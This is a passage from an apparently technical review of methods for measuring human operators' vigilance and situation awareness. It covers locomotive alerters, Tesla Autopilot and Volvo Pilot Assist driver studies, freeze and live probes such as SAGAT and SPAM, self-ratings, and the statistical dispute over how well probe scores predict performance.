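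The driver answered every prompt in time, but the pattern was a warning sign, because an alert driver would usually have responded to the light before the whistle sounded. The locomotive's recorder had stored these responses. The Transport Accident Investigation Commission criticised the industry for making little use of such records, and reported an estimate that sending each whistle alarm to the control centre would cost about $100 per locomotive.

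The railway company had already drafted a rule to detect clusters of late answers. It admitted that the rule would not have caught this driver, because his late answers were too far apart. A stricter rule might stop trains whose drivers were just busy with something else in the cab.

### The detection response task

Laboratories use a more sensitive prompt called the detection response task. *Road vehicles* (2016), the international standard ISO 17488, describes how to use it to measure how much of a driver's attention a second activity, such as a phone conversation, takes up.

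The participant presses a button in response to a small signal, which may be a red light on a stalk attached to the head, a light in the view ahead, or a vibration on the skin. Each signal comes at a random time three to five seconds after the previous one and lasts until the participant responds, or one second at most. A response counts as a hit if it begins between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the signal. An earlier response counts as premature, because nobody can react that fast, and the signal counts as missed if no response begins in that period. The examiner compares the participant's response times and hit rate with those from a session without the second activity.

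The press itself is easy, so when answers slow down or stop, the usual explanation is that something else is occupying the person's mind, a demand researchers call cognitive load. Fast, complete answers suggest spare capacity, which is attention the person could give to something new.

The task can pick up small differences in load. Young, Hsieh and Seaman tested the vibrating version with 16 people in a laboratory and 15 on the road in *The Tactile Detection Response Task*. The participants also did an easy or slightly harder spoken memory exercise. The harder exercise slowed their responses by 90 milliseconds in the laboratory and 135 on the road, and they missed 4 to 5 percent more signals.

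Response time is usually more informative than hit rate. When NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, compared versions of the task, participants who were not driving detected so many signals that their hit rates could not distinguish an easy activity from a harder one. The same would probably happen with an operator at a desk.

An examiner needs both the hit rate and the average response time, because response times exist only for signals that the person answered. NHTSA found that two minutes of data, or about 30 signals, gave the best sensitivity. If an operator dozes for 12 of those 120 seconds, she will miss about three signals and her hit rate will drop to 90 percent, but her average response time may not change.

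The hit rate is also easy to fake. Someone who ignored the signals and tapped the button every two seconds would score close to 100 percent, because a tap would nearly always fall within the permitted period. However, their average response time would be about one second, which is very slow, and many taps would come when no signal was waiting. Anyone adapting the task for use at work should therefore count unprompted presses too.

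ISO cautions that the scores have no direct relationship to crash risk. It gives the example of a driver who watches a pedestrian for several seconds. Watching takes little mental effort, so the driver may respond to every signal quickly while not looking at the road.

### Fourteen new users of Tesla's Autopilot

Most of this evidence comes from short experiments or accidents. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to volunteers to find out what happens when people drive with prompts for weeks. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, analysed the results for 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, after an hour and a half of training. Cameras recorded the driver, the display and the road.

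Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to supervise it. At the time, it checked for the driver's hands only by sensing force on the steering wheel. If it sensed none for a while, it showed a silent reminder: an icon of hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and a message asking for a slight turn of the wheel. If the driver did not respond, usually within 15 seconds, the icon turned red and one tone sounded, then two. Finally, a continuous tone sounded, the car slowed down, and the driver could not use Autopilot again for the rest of the trip. The driver could end the sequence earlier by nudging the wheel, turning a small dial on it or pressing a stalk.

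The volunteers drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings. Of these, 98 percent ended at the first, silent stage, after about three seconds on average. Another 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. One driver had 12 of the lockouts. This table shows how the drivers changed over the month.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
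| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a reminder that did not escalate | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Time to put a hand on the wheel, if both were off | 2.77 seconds | 2.81 seconds |
| Warnings that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80 percent | 43 percent |

First reminders rose by 26 percent and escalations fell by 64 percent. The drivers were doing better if judged by response times alone, since their reminders were shorter and few answers came very late.

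Mueller and colleagues used camera footage to compare drivers' behavior in the first and fourth weeks, from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it. The share of that time drivers spent with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent on activities unrelated to driving, such as using a phone or eating, rose by nine points. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

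The 26 percent rise probably understates the change. In the first week, most reminders went to drivers who were holding the wheel but not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Combining the first and last rows of the table suggests that reminders to drivers with both hands off rose from about 50 per 1,000 miles to about 190.

The evidence about where drivers looked is weaker. Glances down or over the shoulder rose by nine points, but glances at the car's display fell by eight, so the time spent looking at the road probably changed little. About a third of the reminders also had no usable gaze data, often because of darkness or sunglasses.

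### Why answers improved while attention declined

The simplest explanation is that the drivers learned that the system measured force on the wheel and penalized only late responses. A driver who knew this could pick up a phone, wait for the blue light, nudge the wheel and go back to the phone. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in the institute's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that such training teaches people that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

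Under this explanation, drivers who answer prompts quickly also tend to be inattentive to the road. Someone who expects a reminder can be ready to answer it but not to react to a stopped car, and someone who takes many short breaks from driving gets a lot of practice at answering.

Drivers with both hands off took as long to reach the wheel in week four as in week one, so their reactions did not get faster. The reminders probably became shorter because drivers had learned how hard to nudge the wheel. The fall in escalations may be a real benefit, because long lapses are more dangerous than short ones. However, IIHS points out that short lapses can become so frequent that the attentive periods between them have little value.

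The study was also limited to 14 people, 12 of them men, who were getting used to a new car as well as to Autopilot. It examined behaviour only around the warnings, not over whole trips.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a companion study, covers part of that gap. The researchers recorded 29 people who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks, and analysed all their highway driving above 25 mph where the video was clear enough. The Volvo's Pilot Assist also steered, controlled the speed and reminded drivers to hold the wheel. Volvo changed the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The table shows the share of time drivers spent on distracting activities that occupied their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

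| Group | Weeks 1–2, driving manually | Weeks 1–2, with Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, driving manually | Weeks 3–4, with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: original software (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B: improved steering (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C: improved steering and stronger reminders (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at first, and more distracted later. Group B's result is more striking because its drivers kept a hand on the wheel practically all the time, as the reminders required, and still spent a quarter of their time on something else. But in the second half of the month, group B used Pilot Assist for only 36 minutes in total and group A for an hour, so one or two drivers could have caused the increase in distraction.

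Group C supplied much more data, about 26 hours with Pilot Assist. Its reminders changed colour and had more urgent sounds, yet its drivers were the most distracted. This doesn't show that the stronger reminders failed, because the researchers had recruited this group under different criteria and its training had emphasised the benefits of the system. It does show that drivers can be very distracted despite insistent reminders to hold the wheel.

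### Choices in designing a prompt

People can learn to anticipate a prompt that comes at fixed intervals. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Concern regarding a vigilance timing cycle* contains a confidential complaint about a locomotive's vigilance device and the train company's reply. The company had switched to random intervals of up to 65 seconds, following a recommendation made after two incidents, because it believed that random timing stops drivers from answering by muscle memory. The Tesla drivers' behaviour makes this plausible, but the company cited no comparison of the two methods. Random timing prevents anticipation, but a driver can still press the button by reflex whenever the light comes on.

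To stop drivers from resetting alerters by reflex, the NTSB recommended in 1999 that all American locomotives on lines without automatic collision protection have an alerter that takes some thought to reset. The Federal Railroad Administration had already declined to act on an earlier recommendation of this kind.

There is little evidence on how well such alerters work. *Effectiveness of Cognitive-Based and Conventional Alerters for Locomotive Engineers* (Dattel, Popkin and Pollard, 2002) compared a simple mental task with a conventional alerter, but the first phase of the study had only four participants, all university students.

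What the person has to think about also matters. A prompt that asks the chemical plant operator to add two numbers would show that she is awake and able to think, but she could answer it without looking at the plant. Asking for the position of the cooling valve would send her to the right display, but the question would have to change each time, or she would learn to copy a single number without considering what it means. Questions about the plant would also take longer to answer than simple sums, perhaps when she is busiest.

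The interval between prompts determines how long a lapse can go unnoticed. *System Analysis on Driver Monitoring System for Mainline Railway* (Mok, 2024) describes a British device that waits 60 seconds before warning the driver, who then has 5 seconds to respond. If a driver travelling at 125 mph (56 metres per second) falls asleep immediately after moving the power handle, the brakes come on 65 seconds later, after the train has covered 3.6 kilometres. The train then needs more distance to stop. If the driver falls asleep just as the warning begins, the train covers 280 metres before the brakes come on. The average is about two kilometres if the lapse is equally likely at any moment between these two.

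British trains also have a separate system that brakes automatically at red signals, so the vigilance device is not the only protection. But the calculation assumes that the sleeping driver does not respond, and the driver at Seddon did. The device also cannot detect a microsleep that begins and ends between two prompts. This is one reason British train companies are trying out equipment that detects microsleeps directly (Leach, *High-tech data gathering to help tackle fatigue among train drivers*).

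Shorter intervals would detect more lapses but interrupt drivers more often. The Australian complaint was that drivers on long journeys seldom touch the controls, so the device could prompt them as often as every 25 seconds. Drivers then had to look away from the track to check whether the flashing light was the vigilance light or another message. An Australian standard gives random intervals of 25 to 45 seconds as an example of current practice on some freight locomotives. At those intervals, a driver who touched no other control would answer about 800 prompts in an eight-hour shift.

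In the Tesla study, drivers looked at the road for 77 percent of the ten seconds before a first reminder, but for only 56 percent of the time it was showing, mainly because they looked at the display. About half of the first reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel. Placing the prompt in the operator's line of sight, or using a vibration, would reduce the time spent looking away from the road, and a better sensor would reduce the number of unnecessary reminders.

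Frequent prompts could in theory make people less responsive. The Federal Railroad Administration (2024) looked for this effect in a pilot study with a small number of engineers in a train simulator and did not find it. This does not contradict the Australian case study, because the agency was looking for engineers who stopped responding to alarms. The Australian crew had kept responding without paying attention, which a record of their responses would not have shown.

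### Interpreting fast and slow answers

A slow response can mean that an operator is busy rather than disengaged. In *This is your brain on autopilot 2.0*, McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues (2024) gave the detection response task to 30 people on two American highways. The drivers responded more slowly when the car was steering itself than when they drove manually. The researchers concluded that supervising the automation was more work than driving, although EEG recordings showed no such difference. Six weeks of practice reduced the extra load, but only on the easier highway. The drivers' minds may also have wandered, since response times can show that attention is occupied without identifying what occupies it.

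At the chemical plant, this ambiguity could make the measure misleading. While the cooling valve slowly opens unnoticed, the operator has attention to spare and may answer every prompt within half a second. When she sees the valve position and starts to work out what is wrong, her answers may slow or stop. An employer who set a maximum response time would then penalise her when she was most engaged.

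Response times are therefore most useful for detecting sleep, incapacity and overload. Several unanswered prompts in a row are a good reason to check on an operator at once, and answers that keep coming later than usual for her are a reason to find out whether she is tired or busy. A quick answer shows only that she could detect a signal and press a button, which the driver at Seddon could also do. An examiner has to ask her about the state of the plant to learn whether she understands it.

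## Running situation-awareness probes

A situation-awareness probe is a question about the operator's work that has a checkable answer, such as how far open a valve is or whether a temperature will rise. In a freeze probe, the examiner pauses a simulation, blanks the displays and asks what the operator remembers and expects. The best-known example is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s. In a live probe, the examiner asks the question while the work continues with the displays visible, and times the answer. The best-known example is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and his colleagues introduced in 1995.

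Both methods measure what an operator knows, but she may not act on it. Pritchett, Hansman and Johnson's *Use of Testable Responses for Performance-Based Measurement of Situation Awareness* describes a flight simulation in which airline crews overheard radio calls suggesting that another aircraft was still on the runway where they were about to land. They should have broken off the landing at once, but they often questioned the controller or each other instead. On a probe, these crews would have scored as aware of the problem.

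### Writing the questions

The questions have to cover what the operator needs to know to do the job. The usual way to find this out is goal-directed task analysis, which Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) describe in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*. An analyst interviews experienced operators about their goals, the decisions each goal involves, and what someone must perceive, understand and foresee to make each decision.

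At the chemical plant, one goal is to keep the reactor cool, and one decision is whether to start the standby pump. For that decision, the analyst writes a question for each level of awareness: the position of the cooling valve, what that position implies about the pump, and when the valve will reach its limit. The analysis takes a lot of time, but an examiner who skips it may ask only about the most prominent readings.

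Air traffic control offers a good model of a complete set of probes. In *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, Endsley and Rodgers (1997) gave controllers a map of their airspace with no aircraft on it. The controllers marked every aircraft they knew of and gave its call sign, altitude, speed and heading. They also had to say which pairs would come too close together on their current courses, and which aircraft would leave the airspace within two minutes.

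Operators of industrial plants usually need to know which way a reading is moving more than its exact value. *SACRI* (Collier and Follesø, 1995) therefore uses questions about trends for nuclear control rooms. An operator says, for example, whether the water level in a vessel will increase, stay the same or decrease over the next few minutes. The question bank has 105 questions, one each about the past, present and future of 35 measurements.

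### Pausing the simulation

Endsley's *Direct Measurement of Situation Awareness in Simulations of Dynamic Systems* (1995) sets out the rules for a freeze probe. The operator first practises answering the questions, and three to five practice pauses are usually enough. The examiner tells her to do her job as usual and to treat the questions as secondary.

A computer then chooses random moments for the real pauses. None should come in the first three to five minutes, while the operator is still forming a picture of the situation, and pauses should be at least a minute apart. At each pause, the simulation stops and all the displays go blank. If several operators work together, they stop and answer at the same time without talking.

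There is rarely time to ask every question, so the computer picks some at random. The operator should answer each one and guess if she is unsure, because she would also act on such guesses at work. The simulation resumes after a fixed time, such as two minutes, whether or not she has finished.

An examiner may ask about a storage tank while a reactor is in trouble, because if every question concerned the reactor, the operator would know where to look when the displays came back. She may also think a question unimportant because she has missed the event that makes it important. The anaesthetist Stephen Small, who tried the method on trainee doctors, suspected in *Measurement and Analysis of Situation Awareness in Anesthesiology* (1995) that random questions make skilled people look less aware than they are, because they cannot quickly recall facts irrelevant to what they are doing. An examiner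 can reduce this problem by leaving out anything that experienced operators would not track.

Pauses could also change how people work. Endsley tested this with six former fighter pilots, who flew 90 simulated missions. In a third of the missions, they knew there would be no pause. In the rest, they knew there might be one, and half of those missions had one. The numbers of aircraft they shot down and lost did not differ significantly between the conditions. This is reassuring, but six pilots are too few to rule out a small effect.

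The examiner scores the answers by comparing them with the simulator's record of the same moment. When the computer cannot supply the correct answer, an expert who has seen all the information does. Numerical answers count as right if they fall within a tolerance, such as 10 mph for an aircraft's speed. A sensible tolerance is the largest error that would not change what the operator should do. Unanswered questions count as wrong.

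### Scoring a pause at the chemical plant

Suppose the chemical plant operator faces the failing pump in a simulator, four minutes before the cooling valve reaches its limit. The simulation pauses, and the computer selects two questions for each level of awareness.

| Level | Question | Correct answer | Her answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the reactor temperature? | 71 °C, give or take 2 | 70 °C | Right |
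| 1 | How far open is the cooling valve? | 85 percent, give or take 5 | 60 percent | Wrong |
| 2 | Is the cooling pump working better than normal, normally or worse than normal? | Worse | Normally | Wrong |
| 2 | Is there enough raw material to finish this batch? | Yes | Yes | Right |
| 3 | If nobody acts, will the reactor be hotter, the same or cooler in ten minutes? | Hotter | The same | Wrong |
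| 3 | Will the product tank be full before the shift ends? | Yes | Yes | Right |

She scores three out of six, with one right answer at each level. Grouping the questions by equipment is more helpful than the total or the scores by level, because it shows that all three wrong answers concern the cooling system. She knows the temperature and has concluded from it that the cooling is fine.

Lucky guesses can also inflate the total. Someone who knew only the temperature and guessed on the four multiple-choice questions would get 2.7 answers right on average. Numerical questions and longer lists of options make correct guesses less likely.

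One pause gives too few answers to judge an operator by. Endsley found that 30 to 60 answers to each question with each design were enough to compare two designs of equipment. An examiner assessing one person will rarely get that many, but can combine answers from several pauses and several simulated faults.

### Asking while the work continues

Strybel, Minakata and colleagues (2009), in *Optimizing Online Situation Awareness Probes in Air Traffic Management Tasks*, tried live probes on nine retired controllers and seven students during 40-minute simulations. Every three minutes, a message with an alert sound asked whether the participant was ready for a question. Participants pressed a button when they had time, immediately saw a single question, and answered it by pressing one of six other buttons. If they did not accept within two minutes, the experimenter withdrew the question.

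Researchers treat acceptance time, from the ready signal until the operator accepts, as a measure of workload, and answer time, from the question to the answer, as a measure of awareness. Strybel, Vu and colleagues explain in *Assessing the Situation Awareness of Pilots Engaged in Self Spacing* that an operator who has the information in memory can answer quickly. One who has to look it up takes longer, but the delay is shorter if she knows where to find it. Without the ready signal, an operator who finished a radio call before answering would have a longer answer time and seem unaware.

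Answer times depend heavily on the question, so they are meaningful only when compared with other people's times for the same question. In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) used the controllers' ordinary telephone line to ask 12 air traffic control instructors questions with two possible answers, such as which of two aircraft was lower. The instructors took almost ten seconds to pick up the phone and another four to answer. The controllers in the 2009 experiment took between 9 and 16 seconds on average, depending on the type of question.

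Acceptance time is harder to interpret. In Strybel and colleagues' test of 13 pilots, it rose with reported workload, but the correlation was only 0.32. Durso and colleagues found that instructors who took longer to pick up the phone had caught more of the errors planted in an earlier simulation. The researchers suggested that these instructors were more reluctant to turn away from the traffic. Slow acceptance, like a slow response to any other prompt, can therefore be a sign of concentration.

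### The same operator with live questions

If the examiner at the chemical plant had used a live probe instead, they would have asked the same six questions one at a time, a few minutes apart, while the pump got weaker. The last column gives the usual response time for experienced operators, which the examiner measured beforehand.

| Question, in the order asked | Time to accept | Her answer | Time to answer | Usual time to answer |
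|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough raw material? | 3 seconds | Yes (right) | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Reactor temperature? | 2 seconds | 71 °C (right) | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Product tank full before the shift ends? | 4 seconds | Yes (right) | 9 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Cooling valve position? | 3 seconds | 78 percent (right) | 14 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Condition of the cooling pump? | 6 seconds | Worse (right) | 31 seconds | 8 seconds |
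| Reactor temperature in ten minutes? | 48 seconds | Hotter (right) | 7 seconds | 7 seconds |

She answered all six questions correctly, so the useful information is in her response times. She averaged 11 seconds, compared with the usual 6, and nearly all of the extra time came from the questions about the valve and the pump. The freeze probe showed the same gap in her knowledge.

She answered the last question as quickly as anyone, though, probably because of the live probe itself. The question about the valve led her to check a screen she had not been watching, and the question about the pump made her think about what she saw there. The examiner had in effect warned her about the fault, and the log shows that she spent the 48 seconds before the last question preparing the standby pump as a result.

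Small noticed the same problem in simulated operations, where even innocent questions seemed to shift the trainees' attention. Questions in a freeze probe can also alert the operator to a fault once the simulation resumes. The examiner should therefore give the most weight to the first answer about a fault and treat later answers as possibly prompted by the questions.

The average response time should include only correct answers, since otherwise an operator could improve it by guessing fast. But an operator who gets only the two easiest questions right could still have a fast average, so the examiner should always report the percentage of correct answers next to it.

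### Memory and knowing where to look

Freeze probes and live probes assume different things about what a competent operator needs to remember. In a freeze probe, operators get credit only for what they can recall or work out without the displays. Durso and colleagues object that controllers don't need to memorise an aircraft's call sign if they can find it when it is time to talk to the pilot. In a live probe, operators get credit for knowing where to look, but less credit the longer they search.

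Durso's group first tried the idea on chess players, in *Expertise and Chess* (1995). An expert, an intermediate player and a novice watched games and answered questions about them. With the board in view, nearly all the answers were right, but the expert was the fastest and the novice the slowest. When the pieces disappeared before each question, the number of right answers separated the players less clearly than response time had, though questions about upcoming moves separated them best. Because it had only three players, the study justified developing the method further but did not prove that it works.

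In the experiment with 13 pilots, seeing the displays helped with facts but not with understanding. The pilots had to keep a set distance behind another aircraft while approaching an airport, and they answered similar questions under both methods. On questions that needed only a fact from memory or a display, they were right 66 percent of the time with live probes, which leave the displays visible, and 33 percent with freeze probes. On questions that required them to work something out, the figures were 26 and 31 percent.

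A quick answer to a live probe about a valve's position shows that the operator can find it when asked, but nobody will ask during a real failure. A freeze probe is better at showing whether she had looked without being told to, but it underrates an operator who checks the valve every few minutes and doesn't try to remember the number. The best questions for a live probe are those whose answer is not on any display, such as what will happen if nobody acts.

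Scoring questions about the present separately from questions about the future also helps. Durso and colleagues found that controllers who did well on questions about the present were sometimes less efficient, apparently because they paid too little attention to what came next.

### Asking operators to rate themselves

It would be easier to let operators judge their own awareness. The usual questionnaire for this is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which its developer, R. M. Taylor, describes in *Experiential Measures* (1995). He based it on how aircrew talked about awareness. Operators rate ten aspects of their experience, which fall into three groups:

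- demand on attention, such as how complex and changeable the situation is
- supply of attention, such as concentration and spare mental capacity
- understanding, such as the quality of the information and how familiar the situation feels

The overall score is understanding − (demand − supply), where each term is the average rating for its group. Suppose the chemical plant operator uses a scale from 1 to 7. On a quiet night she rates her understanding at 6, the demand at 1 and her supply of attention at 6, which gives a score of 11. Once she discovers the failing pump, her demand rating rises to 6 and her score falls to 6, although she now knows far more about the plant. Supervising reliable automation is usually very undemanding, and Taylor acknowledged that the formula may need revising for such work, where people become bored and complacent.

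More fundamentally, people rating their own awareness can't take into account what they have failed to notice. While the operator believed that the cooling was fine, she had no reason to rate her understanding as poor, so her rating would mostly have reflected her confidence. Ratings given afterwards also depend on how well things turned out.

*Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control* (Willems and Truitt, 1999) describes an experiment for the Federal Aviation Administration in which controllers either directed simulated traffic or only monitored it. They took longer to answer live probes when monitoring, especially in heavy traffic, yet they thought their awareness was as good as when they were in control. In the experiment with 12 instructors, those who claimed the best understanding on a version of SART had the most work left at the end of the session, possibly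 because they were thinking only of the present.

Green and colleagues add that critics regard SART as largely a measure of workload. In *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, Salmon compared three ways of measuring awareness, including a freeze probe and post-trial ratings, and found no significant correlation between them. Self-ratings can still be useful alongside a probe, because an operator who rates her awareness highly and then gets the cooling questions wrong is unlikely to ask for help.

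### Where each method can be used

A freeze probe requires pausing the task, so it is usually run in a simulator. Endsley suggests that an examiner could question one pilot while another flies the aircraft, but only with extreme caution. Using a recording is safer. Endsley and Rodgers played 20 controllers the radar pictures and radio calls from real air traffic control errors, and paused the replay to question them. People watching a recording are not doing the job, so their awareness may differ from that of the person who was doing it. The difference is probably smaller for a job that consists mainly of watching.

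A live probe can also work during real operations, particularly if the questions come through a channel the operator already uses, such as the telephone. Answering them still takes attention, though. In Strybel and colleagues' experiment, pilots held their speed less steadily in flights with live probes than in flights with pauses, although several also complained that the pauses were disruptive. Where a moment's distraction could be dangerous, the examiner should use a simulator instead.

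The ready signal lets an operator decline questions when she is busy, so she answers mostly in quiet moments. If she ignores the signal during an emergency, the examiner withdraws the question and learns nothing about her awareness when it matters most. The results should therefore include the number of withdrawn questions and what was happening when the examiner withdrew each one.

Answers are also harder to check in real operations. The plant's records will show where the valve stood, but someone usually intervenes, so the temperature that would have resulted if nobody had acted is never observed. Questions about the future therefore need an expert's judgement, which the expert should write down before seeing the operator's answer.

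### Learned answers and predictable pauses

The simplest way to beat a freeze probe is to read the displays just before they go blank. Small's trainees quickly learned to check the monitors whenever the investigator walked in. The curves vanished immediately, but the numbers took slightly longer, and the trainees managed to read them. Small described this as instinctive, so honest operators may do it too.

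A pause should come without visible preparation, and every display should go blank at the same instant. The timing must also be hard to predict. Endsley reports that people learn to expect pauses that always come at the same time or after the same kind of event. In the study with replayed errors, each controller watched three ten-minute recordings, and each recording paused after about eight minutes and again at the end. Nobody told the controllers about this pattern, but an observant one could have expected it by the third recording. Even when the timing is random, operators can sometimes rule out a pause if they know that none comes in the first three minutes or within a minute of the previous one.

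Operators can also learn the questions, and rotating them delays this but does not prevent it. Collier and Follesø asked 12 of their 105 questions at each pause, and one session had 13 pauses. If the computer picks the 12 completely at random each time, an operator will have seen about four-fifths of the 105 by the end of such a session.

A better defence is to ask about everything the operator needs to know. If she could be asked about any of the 35 measurements, the easiest way to prepare is to follow the plant. When the questions cover only a few topics, operators shift their attention to what they expect to be asked, and their scores rise while they neglect the rest.

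The correct answers also have to vary. Suppose 5 of the 35 measurements are drifting and the other 30 are steady. An operator who says "the same" every time will be right 86 percent of the time without looking at anything. Collier and Follesø avoid this by counting hits and false alarms separately, which gives that operator a hit rate of zero.

This scoring also helps against coaching. A trainer who knows which fault the examiner usually uses can teach operators to say that the pump is failing and the temperature will rise. If some sessions contain a different fault, or none, coached operators will raise false alarms. The employer should not see the questions or the faults in advance.

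An operator can prepare for a live probe because the response clock starts only when she accepts the question. She can hear the ready signal, spend a minute going through all the screens, and then accept and answer quickly. The long delay and quick answer will make her look busy but well informed. The examiner can detect this by checking what she did before accepting. If she made no calls and touched no controls, but opened one screen after another, she was probably preparing. She could also get the answer from a colleague or from software that can read the displays, so the examiner needs to watch her as she answers.

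## How well probe scores predict performance

Researchers agree that people with higher probe scores tend to perform better, but they disagree about how strong the relation is. Its strength matters to an examiner using a probe to decide whether a particular operator is fit to supervise a plant. Much of the disagreement concerns one review and how it counted its results.

### What Endsley's review counted

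The most favourable figures come from SAGAT's developer, Endsley (2021), who examined 243 studies in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*. She found SAGAT sensitive in 94 percent of cases, SPAM in 64 percent, and other live probes in 73 percent.

"Sensitive" here means that the measure detected a difference in awareness that the researchers had expected between groups or conditions, such as between experts and beginners or between users of good and poor displays. Sensitivity in this sense doesn't involve performance.

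The 94 percent covers only the 64 studies that used SAGAT as designed, with real pauses, enough participants and a separate analysis for each question or level of awareness. Across all 152 SAGAT studies, the figure was 85.5 percent. Leaving out badly run studies is reasonable, since a careful examiner wouldn't run the probe that way. But analysing every question separately gives a study more chances to find a difference, which could explain part of SAGAT's lead.

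Endsley found that SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance equally well, with average correlations of 0.46 and 0.41. She also found that SPAM's live questions made performance worse or increased workload in 6 of the 15 studies that checked for these effects. None of the 11 studies that checked for them with SAGAT found any, although small studies can easily miss a modest effect.

### Averaging only the significant results

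Bakdash and colleagues objected to how Endsley had calculated the relation between awareness and performance. She gave a paper a full point if at least one correlation between the two was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. A paper with one significant result out of ten therefore scored the same as a paper with ten out of ten. Papers whose best result came close to significance got half a point, and the rest got none.

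To estimate the strength of the relation, Endsley then averaged only the significant and nearly significant correlations. The typical paper had 24 participants, and with so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to count as nearly significant by her standard. A paper of that size could therefore never contribute an average below about 0.27, even if awareness and performance were unrelated.

Bakdash and colleagues went back to the 46 papers on Endsley's list and could use 38 of them. Those 38 reported 241 correlations, of which 124 were not significant. Including all 241 lowered the average correlation from 0.46 to 0.29. The drop was smaller for SPAM than for SAGAT.

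Even 0.29 may be too high, because Bakdash and colleagues could not include another 139 relations. Fourteen papers had tested these but gave no figures for them because the results were not significant.

So many papers found that a measure predicted performance because they tested each measure several times. If the true correlation is 0.29 and a study has 24 participants, a single test has a 41 percent chance of a significant result. Papers ran a median of three tests for each awareness measure. The chance that all three miss is 0.59 × 0.59 × 0.59, or 21 percent, which leaves a 79 percent chance that at least one is significant. The table extends the calculation to other numbers of tests and to a measure unrelated to performance.

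| Tests in the study | Chance of at least one significant result if the true correlation is 0.29 | The same chance if there is no relation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 5% |
| 3 | 79% | 14% |
| 5 | 93% | 23% |
| 10 | over 99% | 40% |

These figures assume that the tests are independent, but tests on the same people usually aren't, so the real chances are somewhat lower. Still, four tests would give 88 percent, so a fairly weak relation is enough to produce a figure like the 89 percent of studies that Endsley's review found to be predictive.

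### What a correlation of 0.26 means for one operator

Bakdash et al. (2021) also carried out a wider meta-analysis, which statistically combined 678 correlations from 77 papers and covered ten measures of awareness. The average correlation with performance was 0.26, and the plausible range for a single result ran from −0.15 to 0.60. A probe would be a useful guide to performance at the top of that range, but at the bottom, operators with better scores would do slightly worse.

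Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. For a correlation of 0.26, that share is about 7 percent. The remaining 93 percent comes from other factors, such as skill, luck and measurement error.

The table describes 100 hypothetical operators who take a probe and then face a real failure. It assumes that scores and performance both follow a bell curve, and compares the average from the wider meta-analysis with the average from Endsley's.

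| | No relation | Correlation 0.26 | Correlation 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the 50 operators with the best probe scores, how many are among the 50 best performers | 25 | 29 | 33 |
| Of the 10 operators with the worst probe scores, how many are among the 10 worst performers | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With a correlation of 0.26, an examiner who refused certificates to the ten lowest scorers would still certify eight of the ten worst performers. With Endsley's figure, the examiner would certify seven. The choice between the two averages matters for theories of awareness, but neither would justify certifying someone on a probe score alone.

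These correlations are low partly because most tests are short. A few questions and one simulated shift give noisy scores, which lower the correlation. If a probe had a reliability of 0.5, for example, removing all the noise from its scores would raise a correlation of 0.26 to about 0.37. A longer test would achieve part of that increase.

Few researchers have measured how reliable probe scores are. One study of nursing students estimated SAGAT's reliability from how consistently its questions ranked the students, and got values from 0.37 to 0.72. The reviews published so far contain no comparable figures for live probes.

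### Whether all awareness should count

For each study, Endsley asked whether any awareness measure predicted any performance measure. She justified this by arguing that not all awareness is relevant to every aspect of performance, and that most studies use only a few performance measures. A study might therefore test awareness of one thing and performance on another.

The premise is sensible, because knowing how much raw material is left doesn't help the chemical plant operator prevent the reactor from overheating. The correlation between her answers about raw material and her handling of the pump failure would probably be close to zero, and averaging it with the others would make the probe look worse at predicting performance than it is.

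But Endsley used statistical significance to decide which results were relevant. Bakdash and colleagues point out that this is circular, and that someone could just as well declare only the non-significant results relevant. In a fair test, an expert would write down, before seeing any data, which questions should predict which outcomes. At the plant, the expert would pair the questions about the valve and the pump with the time the operator took to start the standby pump. If those pairs showed a strong correlation and the others did not, Endsley's argument would have good support.

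The dispute has widened to the whole field. De Winter and Eisma (2024), two of the researchers behind the dial-monitoring experiment, called the field's terminology "hardly predictive-valid" in *Ergonomics & Human Factors*. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025) replied in *Human factors and ergonomics*, accusing them of cherry-picking. They also rejected the work of both Bakdash teams, arguing that the teams ignored how different aspects of awareness logically relate to different aspects of performance.

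Endsley and Sasangohar then repeat the figures of 89 percent and 0.46. They don't answer the statistical objection that filtering results for significance produces high figures by itself, so it still holds. Their point about relevance also holds, and experiments in air traffic control give it some support.

### Two experiments in simulated air traffic control

Durso and colleagues compared freeze probes, live probes and self-ratings in the experiment with 12 air traffic control instructors. Each instructor directed traffic in a separate 30-minute simulation for each method. Both kinds of probe used three questions about the present and three about the future.

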